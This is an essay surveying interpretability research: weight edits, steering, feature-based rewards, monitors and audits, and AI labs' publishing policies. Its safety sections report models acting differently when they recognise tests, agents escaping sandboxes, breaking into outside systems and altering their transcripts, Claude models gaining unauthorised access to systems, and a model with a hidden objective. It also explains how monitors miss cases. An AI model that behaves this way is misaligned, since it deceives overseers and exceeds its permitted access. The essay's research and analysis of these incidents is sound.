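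The unedited model with thinking mode off is an even more informative baseline, because Alibaba ships the model that way and warns that thinking mode is prone to loops. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test of this baseline with the same token limit. The model scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how one counts answers, and only 6 of 2,000 answers hit the limit. Jonathan Coletti, who rebuilt the edited model, tested the edited and unedited models on MATH-500, each with thinking on and off.

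| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 7.4% | 50.2% |
| Thinking off | 45.8% | 43.6% |

The edited model therefore performs slightly worse than the unedited one when used as Alibaba recommends. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.1 to 4.3 points, and Coletti found smaller losses on GSM8K and IFEval. The edited model with thinking on scored 4.4 points higher than the unedited model with thinking off, but its answers were very long. In the original test, a third of the edited model's answers still reached the length limit, which alone brings the average to at least 10,800 tokens.

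The team replies that switching off thinking raises the score without fixing the weights. That is a reasonable defence of the edit as a repair, and a user who wants long reasoning from this model does benefit. But it doesn't support the headline that Astra made Qwen six times better at mathematics. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that Astra made only one attempt at each budget. More passes did not always help, as the IFEval score was 49.0% after the attempt with 10 passes and 39.9% after the one with 25. A second attempt with 50 passes might have gone much better or worse.

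Edits can also add new computations to a model. In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) had AI agents write small modules, such as a calculator, and attach them to a model whose own weights stayed fixed. The experiment has a strong baseline, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B-Base reached 80% after reinforcement learning with the modules attached and 68% after reinforcement learning alone. On IFEval the difference was only two percentage points, 48% against 46%. But the agents designed these computations rather than discovering them in a trained network, so the gain owes more to programming than to interpretability.

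### Steering a base model to reason

Much of what reasoning models learn may also be how to use abilities they already had. Developers usually start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further to reason at length. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the improvement they could reproduce by steering the base model without changing its weights.

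They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its reasoning. With only 5 to 15 features, the autoencoder had to sort sentences into broad types, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. They then trained a steering vector in the base model for each type. To generate an answer, both models predict the next token. If they agree, the system uses that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the type of reasoning the thinking model is using, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

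The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that steering closes:

(steered − base) / (thinking − base).

If a base model scores 40% and its thinking version scores 80%, a steered model that closes 76% of the gap scores about 70%. Venhoff and colleagues used GSM8K, MATH-500 and a third set of mathematics problems.

| How the thinking model learned to reason | Pairs of models | Size (billions of parameters) | Share of gap closed |
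|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 0.5 to 32 | about 76% |
| Imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 4 | 1.5 to 32 | about 11% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1 | 32 | about 20% |

For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the system steered only 5 to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. The difference between the two methods also appears in models of equal size, so size does not explain it. Among the models trained by imitation, steering closed almost none of the gap for the two smallest pairs and 15 to 20% for those with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

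Using the thinking model directly gives better performance than steering the base model. The steered system also has to run the thinking model to decide when to steer, so it takes more compute and still performs worse. The base model gets a lot of help from the thinking model, which is used to find every token where the base model is about to depart from the thinking model's choice. The steering vectors are also trained on the thinking model's predictions. The 76% share is therefore an upper estimate of what the base model could do if someone only prompted it at the right moments.

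The finding could still lead to a capability gain indirectly, as Hobbhahn and Chan described, if the explanation motivates somebody else's design. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, a developer might find a more efficient way to teach it. Venhoff and colleagues mention that their finding could help developers build reasoning models more efficiently, but their experiment does not include a method for doing so.

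### Rewarding a model for what its features indicate

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, has used a model's features in training. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Rewarding a model for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) is harder because someone has to look up each claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of that checking with probes on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

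Suppose the model writes that a treaty dates from 1848. One probe marks "1848" as a factual claim, and another estimates the chance that it is false. If the chance is high, the system prompts the model in a separate context to decide whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and to write any retraction or correction. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether the change resolves the problem. The reward is the relevant probe's estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and for staying on the subject.

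Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web, labelled the probes' training data. Once trained, the probes were about 90 times cheaper per rewarded correction than Gemini. They also read the activations of the original Gemma, which stays fixed, rather than those of the model in training, so the model can't raise its reward by changing how it represents a false claim internally. It might still learn to write text that the probes misjudge.

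Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on questions that call for long factual answers, with no loss on standard benchmarks. They divide this figure into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve what follows | 35 |
| Corrections fix the claims themselves | 13 |

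The full system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The most useful baseline is the original Gemma, monitored by the same probes and with its corrections inserted into its answers, but not trained on the rewards. This baseline reduced hallucinations by about 31%. For every 100 false claims the original model made, the untrained model with monitoring would make 69, the full system 42, and the trained model by itself 90. A developer gets most of the benefit only by keeping the probes running while people use the model.

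This is the clearest case here of an interpretability method adding to what a developer could sell. The method may not be mechanistic, since a probe can detect a correlate of falsehood without anyone knowing how the model represents truth. Prasad and colleagues argue that this matters little when the probe is used as a reward, provided its estimates are accurate, so that, for example, about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be false are in fact false.

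### Choosing data and removing layers

Features can also guide the choice of training examples. Suppose a developer can train on only 1,000 of 50,000 examples, and the first 500 chosen include many recipes but no legal questions. A sparse autoencoder would show that the features for legal language have hardly been active, and the developer could then add legal questions. Xianjun Yang and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, and reported that it led to better instruction-following than several existing ways of choosing data. Another existing method is to take the examples with the longest answers. It doesn't use the model's internals, so comparing against it is a good test of whether the features are worth the extra work.

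The finding that a language model's deep layers contribute little was useful, but measuring which ones contribute least added almost nothing. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that a layer that hardly changes the residual stream could be removed. They measured the angle between the vectors that enter and leave each block of layers, removed the block with the smallest angle, and briefly trained what was left. Some open models kept most of their accuracy on question-answering tests until nearly half the layers were gone. Removing a quarter of the layers reduces the computing per token and the KV cache by roughly a quarter each. But a rule that ignored the angles and removed the deepest layers except the last did almost as well after the same brief training.

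A model can also skip layers selectively, when they aren't needed. In *LayerSkip* (2024), Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues trained models to draft several tokens with their early layers and check the draft with the remaining ones. This made generation up to 2.16 times as fast on a summarising task. Reading early predictions from an existing model, as the logit lens does, would not have been enough, because the models needed special training and the later layers' check protects the quality of the text.

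### Where simple methods win

Sparse autoencoders have a poor record against simple alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma models towards a concept and of detecting concepts in their activations. A written instruction steered the models better than any method that altered activations. For detection, taking the difference between two average activations, one of the simplest methods, worked better than sparse autoencoders.

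In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets under conditions where good features ought to help, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. Probes built on autoencoder features sometimes outperformed ordinary methods, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

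These are failures of understanding as well as engineering. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, a list of features that helps with neither adds little understanding. One reason for the failures may be that large autoencoders are unstable. Venhoff and colleagues cite a finding that two of them, trained on the same data from different random starting points, share only about 30% of their features. Their own 15-feature autoencoder shared 93% between runs. The method seems able to sort a model's activity into a few broad types more reliably than it can list thousands of separate concepts.

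Some designs make a model easier to understand but directly reduce its performance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced nearly all of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. On simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger sparse models offered a better balance of ability and clarity, though only up to tens of millions of non-zero weights. This supports Casper's observation that making a network easier to interpret usually makes it perform worse.

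### Larger models

All the edits and steering experiments above used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Astra's edit used one with 0.8 billion. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how weight edits fare in a larger model. The researchers gave four Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights, their graded answers to practice problems and 20 forward passes, and asked each to improve itself without training. The models' tools included a function that weakens what a matrix writes along a chosen direction, the same operation as Astra's.

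The model with 27 billion parameters had eight sessions in which it could test a proposed edit on reserved problems before deciding whether to keep it. It kept no edit in five of them. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems with eight answers each. The probability of so large a difference by chance was below 1 in 100,000, so picking the best of eight sessions does not explain it. The smaller models all failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, the 4-billion-parameter model withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve any problems, and the 9-billion-parameter model kept an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. However, each smaller model had only one session, while the largest had many attempts and kept no edit in its first.

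This gain, too, seems to come mostly from releasing ability the model already had. Answers were again being lost because the model ran out of tokens, this time at 16,384, and the task was to reduce those losses. In one example the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times. In a clearer case of released ability, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of a model with strong noise, which left the copy unable to solve almost anything. They then used the intact model to repair it. The copy recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks that played no part in the repair, because it still had those abilities and damage to one block had kept it from using them.

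The larger model gained 6.6 points, compared with 40 in Astra's experiment. The two tests used different problems and limits, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a smaller gain in the larger model if edits mainly remove faults, because a well-trained model has fewer large faults. The gains also do not seem to accumulate easily. Each of the eight sessions started again from the original weights, but *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a system that merges each successful edit and lets the changed model write the next one. It reports that the improved model rarely improves itself again.

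These experiments don't show whether the leading developers edit weights in this way. Those developers can also retrain a model with data or rewards that discourage the fault, an alternative that most of the experiments leave out. Goedecke expects ordinary training to remain the best way to change weights, and expects AI systems to speed up research by improving that training. A direct edit is more attractive to a small laboratory with one graphics chip and somebody else's model. Fan and colleagues' best sessions took a few hours on a single chip, and the edited model costs no more per token to run than the original.

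## What the same research has done for safety

In 2025 Christopher Potts could name several capability gains from interpretability but no safety success. AI companies now use model internals to audit new models, investigate misbehaviour and monitor their own AI agents. As in the capability cases, how much credit interpretability deserves for this depends on whether a simpler method would have worked as well.

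### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through its existing alignment tests before releasing the model in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so the score revealed little about how it would behave with real users.

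Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by changing the model's activations during the tests. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team compared activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". The team used the difference as a steering vector for recognising a test, and subtracted it.

Suppose the vector has length 1, and activations extend 5 units in its direction during a test but only 1 unit in an ordinary conversation. Subtracting four times the vector reduces the 5 to 1 without changing the rest of the activation. The test prompt is unchanged, but the model's activations now extend as far in this direction as they would in a conversation with a real user. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved roughly 8% of the time.

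That figure is more believable than 0%, but it doesn't measure what Sonnet does for customers. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, or lower, because steering can disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests. Anthropic did learn for certain that it could not rely on the original score.

The obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests. That works to some extent, but test writers have to guess which details reveal that it is a test, and guess again when the next model is better at detecting tests. A quick answer therefore nearly required access to the model's activations, but not a detailed account of its mechanisms. Nanda considers the result important and the method almost embarrassingly simple, and says that years of ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing to it.

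### Turning activations into text

A steering vector helps only if researchers already know which concept to look for. To get ideas about what to look for, Anthropic trained models to describe activations in words. Earlier methods such as *LatentQA* taught a model to answer questions about activations, using examples whose correct answers researchers could work out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a training method that doesn't need those answers.

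Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to recover h. Training both to minimise

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR is the reconstructor, rewards descriptions that contain the information in the activation. If guessing the average activation every time gives an error of 1, a finished pair has an error of 0.2 to 0.4. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries, and by penalising the verbaliser for drifting away from normal language.

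The researchers checked that the descriptions matter by editing one. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. The steering worked about half the time, and when it did, the couplet usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

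The method's first practical use was in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model began writing in it. In the Russian case, they suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne made no difference. The investigators then searched the training data for a cause and found English translations of prompts paired with answers still in the original language.

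This investigation was useful, but the tool was arguably unnecessary. If a model answers English prompts in Russian, its developer has good reason to search the training data for mismatched languages, even without a description of the model's activations.

The stronger case concerns thoughts that a model doesn't write down. In the same audit, descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Nobody can check this directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such descriptions more often in test transcripts than in real conversations, and less often after they rewrote tests to be more realistic, as expected if the descriptions were accurate. In the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the method also revealed unwritten reasoning about how the model's training tasks would be graded.

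Descriptions can also be wrong. Given a text about a royal dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the text never mentions. Themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace a description to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the verbaliser may invent the thought a monitor is meant to detect. This matters less for an investigator who tests each idea in another way, as Anthropic did with the vodka, than for a monitor that raises alarms automatically.

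Computing requirements are another obstacle. The verbaliser is as large as the model it describes, so writing 100 tokens about every token would multiply the computing roughly a hundredfold. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that needs less computing, the Jacobian lens, which uses a single matrix per layer to convert activations into a list of likely words. The matrix averages, over many positions in many texts, how small changes at that layer affect what the model computes later. Their improved version leaves out positions that mostly add noise, and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

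### Monitors in daily use

Unlike an audit, which happens once, a monitor has to work on every conversation. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating activations into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

His team builds them mainly because developers may soon learn less from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors that read only text will miss more.

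OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that also uses model internals. It monitors the company's internal use of its models, with activation probes as the first layer. The later layers are a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. Probes suit the first layer because the model has already computed the activations, so applying a small classifier to them takes almost no extra compute. But if later layers examine only what the probes flag, they cannot catch what the probes miss. For example, if a probe and a reviewer each caught 90% of the bad cases that reach it, together they would catch 81%.

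A much simpler alternative doesn't need access to activations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes asking Claude, after each response, whether the conversation was potentially harmful. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the KV cache. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

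Even a 1% false-positive rate is high when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations will produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of the flags will be correct. Any monitor with similar accuracy, whether it reads text or activations, needs a second check to separate the correct flags from the false ones.

Self-assessment works best against users who misuse a model. It is less suited to catching a model that is itself misbehaving, since that model would be giving the assessment. Monitoring the model's internals has a clearer advantage there, at least in principle, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

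### When simpler methods were enough

The best-known incident of 2026 offers no evidence that interpretability has improved safety. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". OpenAI concluded that its existing monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

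So the simplest available method would probably have been enough. But the transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. The agents had researched how to alter them, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. Henry argues that reading the model's internals could have provided independent evidence. Nobody tried, and METR couldn't even run the model to ask it questions. It might not have worked anyway, because Nanda, Engels and colleagues had written seven months earlier that most interpretability techniques struggle with agents that work through long tasks in complex environments.

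Anthropic has used interpretability in its own investigations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside test environment gave them access to the internet. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey's team helped to investigate, because understanding such cases often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The first remedy, though, was to fix the containment, which doesn't require reading activations.

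Experiments can separate the benefit of seeing a model's internals from the benefit of other kinds of access. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams try to discover it. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter, reports that one team succeeded without a sparse autoencoder. That team had the training data and could write the beginning of the model's answer, so it started a fictional private scratchpad and let the model continue. A team limited to ordinary customer access failed. In this test, generous access mattered more than interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI auditors investigate the misaligned model from this experiment. Auditors with text descriptions of the model's activations traced the misalignment to its cause more often than auditors with other tools. They didn't need the training data, which would make the method valuable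 to outside auditors who seldom get to see that data.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) had similarly mixed results. It used single neurons to detect harmful text without training or labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more informative about "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. An ordinary exam would not reveal this, because a model can give the same wrong answer whether a fact is gone or only hidden. Briefly retraining the model might bring hidden knowledge back, but it wouldn't explain how the knowledge had been hidden.

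### Why two teams changed their main aim

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Under what it calls pragmatic interpretability, the team picks problems that matter for the safety of highly capable AI and suit its skills. It then measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test now and which should track a larger goal. For example, stopping today's models from recognising tests is a proxy for doing the same with future models.

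One reason the team gave was that models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could previously only imagine, so there was more to test. The other was that the useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding, while a nearly full account still seemed far away. The team had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. It learned more from later comparisons in which simple probes beat the autoencoders. Nanda still recommends autoencoders for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. But in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, he said the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

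Anthropic's team made a similar change. Lindsey writes that it used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Understanding networks fully had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well and colleagues investigating misbehaviour needed help at once.

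Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks the pessimism comes partly from misreading old evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. The standard counterexample was InceptionV1, an image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. If this holds for language models, researchers can skip untangling features. They would still have to explain how huge numbers of readable neurons combine to produce a lie, so the result makes the ambitious goal more plausible but doesn't bring it within 18 months.

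Proxy tasks can stop tracking the real goal, and *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports DeepMind's change of direction, criticises the team for not explaining how researchers would notice. For instance, a steering vector might stop a model from mentioning tests but leave it able to recognise them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that competition with methods that need fewer resources will select whatever scores well instead of whatever produces understanding. That is a real loss for science, but a safety team has to choose the tool that works, just as an engineer does when choosing an attention layer that needs less compute.

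### Whether narrower work is less risky

In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan expected foundational insights to carry more capability risk than detection methods, and Convergence Analysis advised researchers to choose safer subjects within the field. The detectors and audits of the past two years mostly support both positions. Knowing which direction in Sonnet's activations represents a test gives a rival no obvious way to build a stronger model. The technique could help a rival, though, since GPT-6 Astra used the same kind of difference between activations to stop Qwen from looping.

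Investigation tools carry more risk than detectors because developers can apply them to any fault. The search that found why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian also fixed a defect that would have annoyed customers, and the same descriptions might help a developer find out why a model fails at programming. Hobbhahn and Chan expected interpretability to help ordinary development in this way, and such help would not show up in the record of published architectures.

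In the publishing rule, narrower work probably lowers c, the months by which one use of a result speeds up capabilities, because a monitor doesn't give researchers ideas for a successor to the transformer. It may raise p, the chance that somebody uses the result, because a working tool is easier to adopt than a theory. For text descriptions of activations, r was close to zero because another researcher, Chalnev, had independently developed a very similar method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned while preparing their paper. Keeping their method secret would therefore have delayed capability gains very little. They released their code and trained versions for popular open models.

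The shift away from full understanding lowers the risk that worried Bushnaq, who expected the deepest insights to be the most dangerous. It also gives up some of the possible benefit. In the discussion of DeepMind's announcement, one critic objected that major discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could not have planned his around their usefulness. Another participant replied that the same curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI and so helped create the danger. Cammarata's account of InceptionV1 partly supports that reply, because the changes that made its successors easier to understand were ones engineers had made to help deep networks learn.

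## What AI labs and researchers say about publishing, and what they do

A new monitor or audit method helps other developers only if its inventors share it. AI companies publish only short statements about sharing research and make the important decisions in private. Judging by what they release, they are much more open about interpretability than about how they train their best models, but outsiders can rarely tell how much a company holds back or why.

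### OpenAI's charter and GPT-2

OpenAI published most of its research in its early years. In its 2018 charter, which is still on its website, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter sets no rule for this and doesn't specify who would review research, what specific grounds would justify a delay, or whether an explanation of how a network works counts as safety research.

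The first prominent test came in February 2019, when OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but released only the smallest of the model's four versions, which had 124 million parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version to produce spam and false news. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. By then, two students at Brown University had trained and released their own copy of the largest version, about six months after the announcement.

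*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, distinguishes between sharing findings, methods and models. OpenAI shared its findings on GPT-2 and much of the method, but delayed releasing the model. GPT-2 is therefore an imperfect precedent for interpretability, where the worry is mostly about sharing findings. OpenAI was also trying to prevent misuse of GPT-2 itself, whereas critics of open interpretability research fear that it will help somebody build a stronger model.

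Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now thinks the worry about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says it led the company to "iterative deployment", releasing successive models and learning from how people use them. The harmless outcome doesn't show that the delay was unreasonable, since nobody knew in February 2019 what people would do with the model. Altman's five principles cover topics such as access to AI, prosperity and resilience, but not the publication of research.

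The charter's forecast has largely come true, though because of competition as well as safety. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 cited both as reasons for leaving out the model's architecture and training method. OpenAI still publishes interpretability research, including its 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers, but those models needed so much computation that competitors had little reason to copy them.

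### Anthropic's line between capabilities and safety

Anthropic has explained its position more fully. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds:

- Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. It includes work that makes language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning.
- "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless.
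- "Alignment science" examines whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work. Anthropic puts mechanistic interpretability here.

Anthropic generally doesn't publish the first kind, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. It applied similar caution to its first Claude model, which it trained in spring 2022 and kept for safety research. It released Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models narrowed.

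These categories describe the purpose of a project better than its effects. If engineers found a rule for discarding entries from the KV cache, their project would count as capabilities research, because the rule makes models more efficient. If the interpretability team found the same rule while studying attention heads, the project would count as alignment science, but a competitor could save just as much memory with it.

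A reader raised this problem with Anthropic soon after it published its views, citing Hyena as an architecture that drew on the company's interpretability research. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company does not consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe.

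So Anthropic's stated policy doesn't exempt interpretability research. Olah's description resembles the publishing rule given earlier, but outsiders don't know what estimates Anthropic makes or who makes them.

### Delays at Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. One current researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the 2017 transformer paper today. Slashdot's *DeepMind is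 Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces much of the report.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind stopped the publication of some papers altogether, though the company replied that it still shared much of its research. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions that the company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The head of Iris.ai, a European startup, warned in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the restrictions would slow innovation. These articles all rely on the *Financial Times*, so they don't confirm one another. Still, seven scientists is a fair number of sources for a report of this kind. Most of the reasons they gave were commercial, and none was a concern that publishing would make dangerous AI arrive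 sooner.

An interpretability paper could fall under the embargo if it revealed how Gemini works or how to run it more cheaply. DeepMind's interpretability team partly avoids this problem by studying Google's open Gemma models. In early 2026, Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring how open models work internally, announced new collaborations with Google DeepMind and Anthropic and said it had added Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying Gemma. DeepMind's team also published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in March 2025, weeks before the newspaper's report. Those results may have been easier to release because they reflected badly on a research method and not on a Google product.

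Commercial pressure on DeepMind had not eased by 2026. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) describes the lab as more tightly focused on improving and selling Gemini, to the regret of researchers who valued open-ended science. This focus gives DeepMind more reason to delay papers, but the article doesn't show that the review of papers changed.

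Later in 2025, Meta began requiring an additional review before its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) could publish its work, Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Some members of FAIR felt that this limited their scientific freedom. The dispute reportedly involved Yann LeCun, Meta's most prominent AI researcher (The Decoder, *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*). The reason for the change, according to heise online's *FAIR*, was that other companies could benefit from FAIR's results. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had prevented anyone from publishing. Both accounts could be true, because a review can delay a paper for months or discourage a researcher from writing it without forbidding publication.

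The leading Chinese developers have published much more about the design of their best models than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have. Alibaba, Xiaomi and MiniMax all published their tests of gates or learned sinks, even though the change MiniMax tested did not help. Anthropic would class all of this as capabilities research and generally keep it private. The Chinese companies have less to lose by publishing because they also release the weights of many models, from which competitors can work out most of the design. But they have not promised to keep publishing, and they could stop if they no longer released weights.

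### Anthropic's interpretability record

Since 2021 Anthropic's interpretability team has published much of its work on a dedicated website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The table shows the number of entries in RSS Parrot's automatic copy of the site's news feed, which runs to July 2026. The last column covers only the posts titled "Circuits Updates", which collect small or unfinished results.

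| Year | All entries | Circuits Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 |
| 2024 | 13 | 8 |
| 2025 | 19 | 7 |
| 2026, to 6 July | 6 | 2 |

The team seems to have become more open over time, although entries range from a paragraph to a book-length paper. The 104-day gap between entries from 19 December 2025 to 2 April 2026 is weak evidence of a new policy of secrecy, because the site had slightly longer gaps in 2022 and 2023. The team had also published six entries in 2026 by early July, the same number as by that date in 2025.

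The informal updates matter because they contain results that would otherwise go unpublished. Anthropic introduced the May 2023 update by explaining that some items were early ideas and others were minor points that would probably never become papers. In the October 2026 update, Ayonrinde and Lindsey use the same introduction and ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The update describes the improved Jacobian lens, and the team also released the code, ready-made lenses and an online demonstration. Releasing a tool helps both safety researchers and anyone who wants to improve a model more than a description would, because they can use it the same day.

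Anthropic has not released all of its interpretability tools. In December 2021 it linked on its site to the code for PySvelte, a small program for making interactive diagrams, but only described Garcon, the system the team used to study large models. These choices are weak evidence of how cautious the company is, since software built for one company's computers is often useless elsewhere.

Anthropic has published several foundational insights, the kind of work that Hobbhahn and Chan considered riskiest, including its studies of induction heads and SoLU. In 2023 it also published work tracing an unexpected pattern in the residual stream to Adam, a standard training algorithm. Anthropic's review therefore doesn't block all foundational interpretability research, though it may have blocked particular findings that would have been more useful to competitors.

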